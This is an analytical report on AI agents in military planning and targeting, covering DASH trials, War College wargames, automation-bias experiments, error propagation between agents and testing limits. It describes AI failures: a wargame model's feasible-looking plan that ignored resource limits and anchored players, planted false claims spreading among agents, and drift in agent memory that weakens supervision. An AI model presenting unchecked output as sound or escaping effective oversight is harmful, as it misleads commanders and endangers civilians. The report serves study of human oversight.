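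Luck can't explain the whole gap between the winning tool's 97% and the human crews' 48%. If each plan counted once, graders must have checked at least 29 of the tool's plans, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 97%. But the human figure appears to describe typical performance, so the published comparison sets the best tool against the average crew. The other six tools might have scored 90% or 50%. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best of each.

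A buyer can reasonably reply that the Air Force would buy only the best tool. That is a good argument for looking at the winner, provided that someone tests it again on problems its programmers have not seen. Ohlund said planning staffs could not yet use any of the tools, including the winner, in operations, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The Air Force did not name the companies or describe their software, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 97% came from a language model. Some of the tools did use language models. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the DASH-1 tools as "agentic AI". Raft, a software company that took part, combined agents and language models with simulated radar, chat and voice feeds, according to its announcement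 in Defense and Munitions, *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. Ohlund warned that language models without training in military jargon might hallucinate, producing invented or irrelevant output, though his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3.

Producing 6,000 solutions in an hour looks more like a conventional program working through combinations than a language model writing out plans. A tool might use a language model only to read the commander's guidance and ordinary code for everything else. If the best tool worked that way, its score is weak evidence of how well agents draft intelligence summaries or target packages.

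### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of these decisions in one trial. Tools from different companies identified objects, matched forces to them and generated courses of action, and an orchestrator from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could now do five or six such tasks in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way, and *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports no error rate.

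The laboratory has since run another DASH, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports on workload, the orchestrator and faster purchasing, but again not on accuracy. These trials resemble the planned agent systems more closely than DASH-3 did, because one tool's output becomes another's input. A viability rate for the whole chain would therefore be more informative than another for a single tool.

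### Judgement in the War College games

The US Army War College has tried language models on broader questions than which aircraft to send. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes two of its exercises in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

The game on 18 July concerned the Army's forces in the Pacific. The organisers discouraged the players from using Donovan at the start because of what they had seen in earlier games. Once permitted, the players immediately asked it for a solution. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the first recommendation anchored the team's thinking, and that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

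On 1 July, Army strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The facilitator noticed afterwards that the group had not considered Taiwan, though earlier classes had when the island was more often in the news. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it, and Donovan had not brought it up.

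Wilcox and Metcalf think the missing island shows a limit of the technology itself. They argue that command needs abductive reasoning, which they describe as deciding in the face of the unknown, while language models can only extend patterns from their training data. They also report that earlier War College experiments found models unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about geography and at remembering material over long periods. An agent staff would have the same models carry out strings of tasks without supervision. A good staff officer treats the commander's problem as his or her own, and Wilcox and Metcalf also doubt that someone who hands the thinking to a machine will understand the plan well enough to brief it and answer for it.

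The two games are too little evidence for the general claim about machines. In the July crisis exercise the students missed Taiwan too, and only the facilitator, who had watched earlier classes, saw the gap. One older model's failure to raise one subject doesn't show that no model could. The anchoring example is more persuasive because it shows how a plausible first draft took up half an hour that the team could have spent on its own ideas. But people also cling to first drafts by colleagues, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how a comparable team did without Donovan. They accurately call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Scale AI itself concedes in a paper on wargaming, *Agentic Warfare*, that such pilots produce "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchases, though it wants the Pentagon to respond by adopting more AI.

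### Plans with checkable limits

In these trials, machines did best when a plan had to satisfy written limits. A course of action in DASH-3 has to respect fuel, range, arrival times, the weapon's suitability for the target and other conditions. Suppose there are ten conditions and a planner gets each one right 93% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the whole plan will work about 48% of the time. A program that gets each condition right 99.7% of the time will produce a working plan about 97% of the time. The actual number of conditions in DASH-3 is unknown, but because one mistake is enough to make a plan fail, a planner who averages fewer than one mistake per plan can still fail about half the time.

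Software can also search far more options than a person can. Twelve aircraft, 8 weapons, 6 routes and 5 refuelling options make 2,880 combinations. A program can test each one against the limits and discard those that fail, while a person with 16 minutes can work through three or four. Ohlund also said, "The computer does not forget." Many of the operators in DASH-3 forgot or misremembered what they had read in the packet.

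This method is weak when nobody has entered a relevant condition. A tired planner makes scattered mistakes, so one of three plans may be sound even if the others are not. But if a program has no rule about clouds, every plan it proposes for an overcast target can contain the same mistake, and choosing the second option won't help. This may be why a single correction could add more than 20 percentage points to one company's result. Such errors are easy to fix once someone has found them, but until then a long list of options offers less choice than it appears to.

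In mission analysis, the staff is still working out what the conditions are. It has to notice that a port is too small, or that an ally fears a flow of refugees, before anyone can turn that into a limit for a program to check. No list exists to test the answer against, and experienced planners disagree about what should be on one. The agents at the Army college wrote a clear mission statement but left out the risk assessment. A search through thousands of combinations would not have revealed that omission, which is a different kind of failure from sending an aircraft too far.

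Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the machines' advantage. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a test in which four Brazilian Air Force analysts and an offline language model answered the same ten questions on the fundamentals of the analysts' doctrine. Three analysts got all ten right, and the fourth analyst and the model each got eight. The model took 7 minutes, while the analysts took between 15 and 42. The analysts knew the material and had time to think. The test was very small, and recalling doctrine is not the same as combining forces. Still, DASH-3 might have ended much closer if the operators had faced problems from their own field. The U.S. Air Force could find out by giving the same crews both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

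Checkable limits improve a language model's plans only if something in the system checks them. The plan that misled the War College players read as feasible but broke resource limits that a simple program could have tested, and apparently nothing in the system tested them. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, an earlier article from the War College's research, recommends hybrid systems that combine generative models with software that follows explicit rules. The language model could read the reports and propose a plan, and the rule-based software would reject the plan if supplies ran out on the third day.

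Commanders risk coming to prefer whatever such a system can score. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares this to Vietnam, where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used enemy body counts to measure progress. In the invented bridge example, software could reliably rule out an aircraft that can't reach the bridge before dawn. But the choice between breaking the bridge and attacking the trucks depends on how soon friendly troops will need to cross and how losing the route to the hospital will affect the villagers. A plan can get a perfect score for fuel and timing even if no one has considered the troops' crossing or the villagers' access to the hospital.

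## How well people supervise machine recommendations

Agent Network and the tools in Maven leave the final decision to a person. That person can show automation bias, accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even against other evidence, or algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because a machine produced it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a standard that covers both errors: people should be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An officer who rejects every fifth target file without reading it fails that standard, as does one who approves every file without reading it.

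### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The largest recent military experiment found an aversion to intelligence supplied by AI. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler had 2,015 Israeli military personnel use a replica of a real targeting system to judge proposed strikes. The intelligence came from either AI or human analysts, according to the project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when human officers had supplied the information, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the difference. Explanations also led people to evaluate the AI's advice more thoughtfully,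 according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

These results are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to machine recommendations, although no lives were at stake in the simulation. They are weaker evidence about whether people catch errors, because the reported comparison is between human and machine sources, not between right and wrong recommendations. If the AI's intelligence was as good as the analysts', the participants were rejecting sound advice. A detailed explanation that makes people more willing to approve a strike could also make them more willing to approve a mistaken one. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports how much responses to human and machine sources differed.

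*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which about half of the recommendations were wrong. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were shown pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

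When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Kahn and colleagues also report lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which are the mistakes as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. They think military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study can't separate its effect from other differences between West Point cadets and civilians. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance.

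Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still in testing. The experimenters made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often, so a reassuring description was enough to change the cadets' behaviour. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

The same experiment's high rate of aversion to AI advice is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues report that people in both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. They describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their count of 516 rounds seems to include many in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds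 before any such limit. Limiting the analysis as described would have left far fewer than 516.

The civilian results come from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The least AI-literate people changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some knowledge and experience of AI, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as the overconfidence of beginners. But changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as cause one, and these participants got little more than half of the practice rounds right, so taking advice was often sensible. The rates show how readily people follow AI advice, which is only loosely related to how well they catch its errors.

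*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy barely responded to AI labels. The trainees watched clips of a person who walked towards or past a soldier and produced either a weapon (a rifle or gun) or a harmless object (a camera or phone), and had to decide whether to shoot. Each clip had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label. The labels made no significant difference to the 54 trainees who saw clear footage, or to another 27 who saw it darkened and blurred.

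The researchers conclude that people rely on their own eyes in simple scenes, but the trainees often got these scenes wrong. The published coefficients imply that, with clear footage and a person in military clothing, trainees chose correctly about 94% of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32% of the time if the person held a camera. A correct label would have raised the rate for cameras to 35%. There is no sign that the labels stopped trainees from shooting at people with cameras, though the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

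*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was non-lethal, its precision was high, people kept some control and an international body oversaw it. Their answers suggest they wouldn't approve every recommendation, but a survey of attitudes can't establish how they would handle a wrong one when tired.

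### Checking a picture and checking a brief

The West Point cadets had two advantages that a staff officer may lack. They could see the evidence in the picture, beside a guide to what each feature meant, and they gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer who reviews an agent's draft usually reads the draft first. The War College players who spent half an hour on Donovan's flawed plan also started from the machine's answer.

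Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one form of automation bias, in which people follow bad advice. They could not measure the other form, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. The second form is more relevant to staff work, since most failures in AI-written briefs on MA-Bench were omissions.

People do much worse in some tasks where the answer is a matter of judgement. In *AI Knows Best* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors who saw an AI's suggested answer were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and crowd workers in 75.5%. People without AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, so the 66% isn't directly comparable with the cadets' 8%. Still, if 50 of a thousand recommendations are wrong, reviewers who accept 8% of the wrong ones let four through,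 while reviewers who accept 66% let through 33.

Reliable software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 good summaries has less reason to open the sources for the next one, even though it may be missing a report.

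### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the agent's summary in the invented bridge example leaves out the note about villagers crossing to reach a hospital. A reviewer who has an hour but only the target folder will find a consistent file. To find the note, the reviewer would need the original reports and enough time to search several hundred of them.

The reviewer also needs information that did not pass through the agent, such as from a phone call to the civil affairs team or a new image taken by day. Two documents that draw on the same agent's summary can agree and both be wrong. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends confirming a model's identification of a person through other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. It also says the analyst and commander must understand how the model arrived at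 both the target and its stated certainty.

None of this helps unless the reviewer can refuse a recommendation. Formal authority to do so may mean little if approving takes one click but refusing requires a written justification, or if standing procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that in that case the fault would lie with the organisation rather than with an individual's bias.

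A reviewer may also need to refuse lawful targets. Shereshevsky stresses that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them, and that armed forces have left many lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. In Shereshevsky's illustrative example, a human process finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, which is more than 180 times as many. A reviewer who checks only whether each target is lawful could approve far more destruction than before without making a legal error.

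### A thousand targets in a day

If a force attacks a thousand targets in 24 hours, a pace reported from the start of the war with Iran, a single reviewer would have an average of 86 seconds for each target file. Ten reviewers working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per file.

| Reviewers at work at any moment | Time for each file |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 42 | 1 hour |
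| 167 | 4 hours |

These numbers assume that nobody rests. Working in 12-hour shifts doubles the number of people the headquarters needs, and requiring two people to read each file would double it again.

The calculation does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because staffs prepare and check many files in advance. Israel, for example, announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to build a "bank" of targets before any war, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. In earlier conflicts, its air force had run out of known targets after a few weeks. The directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, who may already have spent days on a file in the bank.

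When a target file was prepared before the fighting, the reviewer mainly has to confirm that it is still right. Fourteen minutes may be plenty to confirm that a radar has not moved, but far too little to find out who now uses a building that analysts last examined a year ago. Targets found during the fighting have no such earlier file. If agents mainly add targets of this kind, the calculated minutes per target will be closer to the actual review each one gets.

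### Judgement that moves upstream

Davidovic objects that the important judgements come before approval, so more time for approval would not answer the objection. In the bridge example, an agent that has to find out how the brigade gets its supplies might treat this as a question about military trucks and never open the civil affairs reports. The hospital would then be left out without anyone having decided it was unimportant, and the reviewer would have no rejected item to reconsider.

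Davidovic adds that an agent helps decide when to involve a person. Its designers can write a rule for this, such as asking for help when confidence is low, but a language model may still have to interpret the rule. An agent with memory might recall that tree shade changed a vehicle's colour last time, and so proceed with less certainty than it would otherwise require. Two situations that look identical to the officer could then produce different recommendations.

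Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor to show why a final signature isn't enough. A police officer reports that the suspect was near the crime and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must help explain why this target was hit and not another.

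One objection is that staffs have always filtered information for commanders. If control over the evidence were enough to make the final decision empty, commanders with ordinary staffs would not be exercising judgement either. The analogy strengthens this objection because the person who hides the alibi is human. Davidovic can answer that a human staff still supplies human judgement, even if it isn't the commander's. That answer is sound, but it relies entirely on the presence of a person and doesn't establish that an agent filters information worse than a human staff does.

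The evidence on how well people can supervise agents is mixed. An agent can keep an exact log of every document it opened, which few analysts could reconstruct from memory, and it doesn't get tired after two hundred reports. However, copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things, so they can't correct one another as a mixed human staff can. A commander can also learn over months that a particular intelligence officer exaggerates, but learning an agent's habits is of little use if its model or memory has changed since last week.

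The reply is therefore strongest when an agent summarises a fixed set of reports, lists what it left out, and passes its draft to an analyst who knows the material. It is much weaker when the agent picks its own sources and nobody has seen the ones it left out. A fair test would give a human staff and a set of agents the same reports and count how many critical facts each passed to the commander. The Army college trial came close, but it measured how similar the agents' products were to the human ones.

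Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence in War* predicts, contrary to Davidovic, that AI will increase the need for people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make. Military problems are ambiguous and reliable data is scarce, so machines can rarely replace human judgement. That is a good argument for leaving these decisions to people, but an agent that selects its own sources makes some of them itself. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that people will hand technical details to the system and spend more time on larger choices, such as compliance with the law of war. In targeting, though, legality can depend on a detail such as who crosses a bridge and when.

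People could instead watch the agents at work. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so many steps in real time, and expects another AI system would have to do the monitoring. An officer would then supervise that system's performance, which is a different job from judging the evidence about a target.

Richard and colleagues raise a similar concern about testing. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume, among other things, that an operator can supervise the system. Agents weaken this assumption because their reasoning is opaque, they adapt, and they delegate work to one another. The operator loses track of what the system is doing, has less time to step in, and has more to watch. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't assume a system is being supervised just because an operator is present.

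They identify this problem but do not assess it. Assessing it would require experiments on people, which the practices they reviewed don't include. They also argue that an operator can learn how far to trust a system only if its performance is stable enough to serve as a baseline. The West Point experimenters fixed how often the advice was wrong, which made reliance easy to measure. An agent that accumulates memory may perform differently each week, so a measurement of how well officers supervise it could soon be out of date.

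### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some kinds of additional information help reviewers. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while visual explanations made only a slight difference. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether analysis written by a language model helped people predict incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. The analysis produced no significant change in accuracy or in how often people followed wrong advice. These were civilian tasks, but the results are a reason not to treat an agent's explanation of its own target file as a check.

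A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate, and language models that summarised medical records often turned "possible" into a statement of fact. Links to the original reports avoid this problem because reviewers can read the original wording, but they don't help with reports the agent never opened. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For example, reviewers could write down their own view of a target before they see the recommendation, as the cadets did with the aircraft.

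A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers can make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of the errors visible in a file, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. But if half of all errors are omissions that no reader could detect from the file, one reviewer misses 60% of all errors and two miss 52%, so the second adds little. The second reviewer would help more by reading the original reports, or by starting from the no-strike list and recent images without seeing the agent's draft. None of these experiments tested a second review of either kind.

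Training plausibly helps people catch flawed recommendations, but this is unproven. The cadets had a low error rate and doubted more than the civilians did that AI is more accurate than people. Both results are consistent with a benefit from training, but nobody assigned the training at random. A contributor to the law journal JUSTICE recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, along with procedures that encourage critical use. The contributor writes that the Israeli military already does this, but gives no test results. An army could test whether training helps by training half of a class first, then giving everyone the same set of flawed recommendations.

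Brazilian designers of an agent system for headquarters propose recording how often people overrule the software. This rate is easy to record but also easy to misread. Two units may each reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations, but one may have caught all 50 errors while the other rejected 50 sound targets and approved every bad one. A rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading the files. The rate is more useful alongside the time spent on each file, the reasons given for refusals, and later findings about which recommendations were wrong.

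A headquarters could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting files with known faults among the real ones, a method called error-seeding. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 planted faults, the catch rate would be 75%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. The faults should include omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a hospital note found in the original reports. These experiments offer no direct evidence on how well seeding works in a headquarters. Seeding is also dangerous, because someone has to remove every planted target before it can reach a strike order. Exercises are a safer place to start, although reviewers who know they are in an exercise may read more carefully than they do in a war.

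## How errors pass from one step to the next

In the invented example, several agents and officers have each worked from an earlier document by the time the commander reads about the bridge. A handoff is the point where one step's product becomes the next step's input. The recipient usually sees only the finished text, so an error that survives one handoff is harder to find at the next.

### Missing reports and lost caveats

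Suppose the agent's summary in step 1 leaves out the civil affairs note about villagers who cross the bridge to reach a hospital. The planners treat the bridge as a purely military route, and the targeting agent opens a folder that mentions only trucks. The estimator finds no civilians in the folder and enters a low figure for expected harm. The commander receives a number that looks like a finding, although nobody counted the villagers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that most failures in AI-written briefs were omissions of this kind, which leave later readers no wrong sentence to question. A later agent can't restore the note if it never sees the original documents, as is the case for the briefing agent at the Army staff college.

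Phrases that limit how someone may use a fact are also easy to lose. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had agents summarise conversations for other agents in 36 invented office situations. The conversations contained facts needed for the next task and limiting phrases such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". Summaries with no length limit scored about 0.80 for keeping these phrases, where 1 means that all survived word for word and 0 means that all were lost. With a limit of 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, although nearly all the facts survived. The experiment was about privacy, and a target brief is much longer than 25 words, but a summary of a brief could lose a limit in the same way. "The commander chose the bridge" is accurate, but it omits the commander's wish to keep the bridge repairable.

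Language models can make a claim sound more certain each time they rewrite it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and then paraphrase their own output, up to five times. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made the claim sound more certain than the original in 20% of cases after one rewrite and in 40% after five. In sentences from scientific papers, most of the change came with the first rewrite, so a longer chain does not always make the problem worse. In whole radiology reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2–5% of sentences. When told to preserve certainty, the models were about as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it, but they still changed the certainty of about 40% of the scientific sentences.

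*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the form of the handoff. An agent that can barely decide between two readings of the evidence still has to produce one query, one label or one database entry. If it enters "no other truck crossing" after a near-tie, the entry looks the same as it would after a thorough survey. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering. They found that later agents were less overconfident when they received a signal of the earlier uncertainty, and propose passing on part of the model's internal state. Other software might use that, but a planner would get more from a plain sentence such as "nobody has looked north of the town".

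### Old data, repeated reports and memory

Each new document can also make old information look recent. Suppose a drone photographs the trucks on Tuesday, the brigade leaves on Thursday, and an agent creates the target folder on Friday. The folder is dated Friday, and so is the brief that another agent writes from it. Unless the brief gives the date of the photograph, the commander can't tell that it was taken before the brigade left. Reports about the Minab school strike also mention outdated intelligence.

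An agent can count the same evidence twice if it treats a summary as independent of its source. For example, one agent summarizes drone images as showing that a brigade depends on a bridge for supplies, and an analyst releases the summary into the database. The next morning, another agent finds both the images and the summary, and reports that two sources show the brigade depending on the bridge. Suppose analysts start with even odds that the bridge is the only supply route, and a report like this is three times as likely when that is true as when it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Counting the same report again raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%, without any new evidence.

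*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how groups of agents store unverified claims, reuse them and treat repetition as support. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adds that agents repeating one unsupported claim can produce a false consensus, which is then mistaken for evidence for the claim.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) planted one false claim in a group of agents, counted how many came to rely on it, and modelled the spread like an infection. Where all the agents could read one another's output, each contact passed on the claim about 37% of the time, and an agent that had accepted it dropped it in only about 2.5% of rounds. In a group of five, the first believer would on average persuade 1.48 others (4 × 0.37) in the first round and have a 97.5% chance of still believing the claim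 itself. The number of believers would therefore grow to almost two and a half times its initial size in that round, then more slowly as fewer agents were left to persuade. Because the experimenters planted the claim, these figures do not measure how often agents invent one.

An agent's memory can bring an error back after someone has corrected it. In step 2, the planning agent assumes that no other crossing can carry trucks. If scouts then find a ford, an officer can correct the plan, but the old assumption may remain in the agent's notes and reappear in next week's plan. Richard and colleagues report that a system can hold both old and updated memories with no way to determine which is authoritative. In one of their scenarios, an agent passes both observations and its own inferences to the next watch, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart.

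Agents can also contradict one another without any of them making a mistake. A supply agent plans for friendly troops to cross a repaired bridge in four days. A strike agent, told to delay the enemy as long as possible, proposes damaging the same bridge so badly that repairs will take two weeks. Each plan is sound given its assumptions, and the conflict appears only when the orchestrator combines them. Richard and colleagues point out that staff officers used to find such conflicts while coordinating with each other, and that this check disappears when an orchestrator takes over that work.

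An enemy who can influence an agent's sources could cause any of these failures deliberately.

### Ten steps at 97%

If each step in a ten-step chain is right 97% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97^10, or about 74%. If a check after each step catches 80% of the errors and someone corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the chance that all ten are right rises to about 94%.

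The checks can't catch an out-of-date record if the checker relies on it too. If all ten steps use the same record of who crosses the bridge, and that record is out of date in 5% of cases, the success rate drops to 0.95 × 0.94, or 89%. Even perfect checks of everything else would only raise it to 95%. The remaining errors can be removed only if someone looks at the bridge again or asks the people who live there.

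All these rates are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Errors in a real chain also depend on each other, and some are harmless. Checks can also raise false alarms. If the check at each step wrongly stops 5% of sound products, about 40% of flawless ten-step chains will have at least one false alarm.

Early checks are valuable because the people making them can still compare the draft with the reports behind it. By the same arithmetic, a single final check that caught 80% of the faulty packages would produce a sound result 95% of the time, slightly better than the ten separate checks. But if the missing note and the original dates never reach the folder, the final check might catch only 30%, and the success rate would be 82%.

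### Sikka's computational limit

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models must fail at some tasks however well they are trained. When the Pentagon announced Agent Network, Defense One contrasted the news with this argument. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, works at Vianai Systems, an AI company, and Varin Sikka is at Stanford University.

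A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If the input has N tokens and the model represents each one with d numbers, a pass through the model takes roughly N² × d operations. The number depends on the length of the input, not on the difficulty of the question. The Sikkas found that a small Llama model performed the same 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem. The time-hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, guarantees that some tasks need more steps than the model performs. The Sikkas conclude that a model given such a task will answer wrongly or be right only by accident, and that a second agent can't reliably check the answer because it has the same limit.

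The bound applies to a single pass, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so a longer answer involves more computation. The Sikkas reply that each pass is still limited and that models may write too few reasoning steps for hard problems. They call this an intuition and leave rigorous analysis for later work. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of research on the type of model behind these systems, concludes that written intermediate steps extend what the models can compute. With unlimited steps, some versions can imitate any computer program.

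Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, partly agree with the Sikkas. They prove that a single model with limited numerical precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length. But an agent that stores its intermediate results and repeatedly calls simple tools can, in principle, perform any computation. They also tested models on 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations each. Working step by step as an agent raised one model's overall accuracy from 73% to 83%, and its accuracy on the longest problems by 35 percentage points. On short problems the agents sometimes did no better than a single answer, or did worse, because one wrong step spoils the result. The proof assumes that every step is right, and when steps can go wrong, a longer chain is still more likely to contain an error.

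*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that for NP-hard problems, which include finding the best possible route or schedule, the chain of reasoning an agent needs grows unmanageably long as the problem grows, unless P equals NP, which is unproven and which most specialists think is false. Conventional programs and human planners face the same limit, and they manage by accepting a good plan that may not be the best.

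Checking a solution often takes far less computation than finding one, as Cook (2025) observes in *Automation and Validation*. The Sikkas' weakest claim is that checking is often harder. Their example is a route through 20 cities, which a checker using brute force would have to compare with about 61 quadrillion alternatives to confirm that it is the shortest. But a standard algorithm from the 1960s finds the shortest route in a few hundred million steps, and the checker can then compare its length with that of the proposed route. Checking whether a route is short enough for an aircraft's fuel takes only 20 additions.

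The Sikkas accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and they mention combined systems and rigorous outside methods as remedies. One of their references for such methods is Vianai, Vishal Sikka's employer, which has a commercial interest in the problem. Their argument is a good reason to leave long calculations to ordinary programs. It has little bearing on the omitted note, because reading a sentence about villagers takes very little computation, and more computing power would not help if the agent never opened the report.

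### What software can check in a target package

External checking works best on numbers, dates or entries in a package that a program can compare with a list. The division might look like this for the bridge.

| Part of the package | What a program can check | What people still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The coordinates fall on the named bridge and match in every document | This is the right bridge |
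| Protected places | Nothing within a set distance is on the no-strike list | The list is complete and current |
| Military function | Every claim links to a report that contains it | The reports are right, and nothing important is missing |
| Age of the evidence | Each observation is newer than a set limit | Nothing has changed since |
| Weapon and aircraft | Range, fuel and timing work, and the modelled damage leaves the piers standing | The data on weather and enemy defences are right |
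| Expected civilian harm | The calculation is correct and uses the latest figures | Who crosses the bridge and when, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Legal review | The required reviews took place in the right order | The advice is sound |

Cook calls consistency checks necessary but not sufficient. If a headquarters displayed a "verified" mark beside a package because it had passed every check in the middle column, it would repeat the confidence laundering that Shi and colleagues describe, with the commander as the reader. The screen should instead name the checks that the package has passed.

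### Why test results may not carry over

Armed forces normally test software before fielding it to find out whether it is reliable enough. Richard and colleagues extracted their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They divide the case for fielding a system into three elements: a claim about what the system will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. They conclude that agents mainly weaken the argument, because even if the testers did everything correctly, the system in the headquarters no longer behaves like the one they tested.

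They attribute this to seven properties of agents: lasting memory, flexible objectives, a growing set of connections, open-ended actions, their own choice of sources, variation that builds up from step to step, and delegation to other agents. These properties weaken eight assumptions behind established tests.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can group similar behaviour and test a sample from each group | It assembles new actions as it works, and two that look alike may have very different consequences |
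| They know what inputs the system will receive | It picks many of its sources while running |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | It may gain tools, databases and subagents after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Early differences steer later steps, and memory carries over |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same |
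| The objective stays the same | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | One agent's freely worded output becomes another's input |
| An operator can control the system | It is opaque and may leave too little time to step in |

The assumption about stable results is probably the easiest to overlook. If testers approve a targeting agent in May, by September it will have stored four months of operations in its memory, but its version number will be the same, so no rule will require a new test. The assumption about objectives fails in a different way. If the agent moves a bridge up its priority list, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output may look the same either way.

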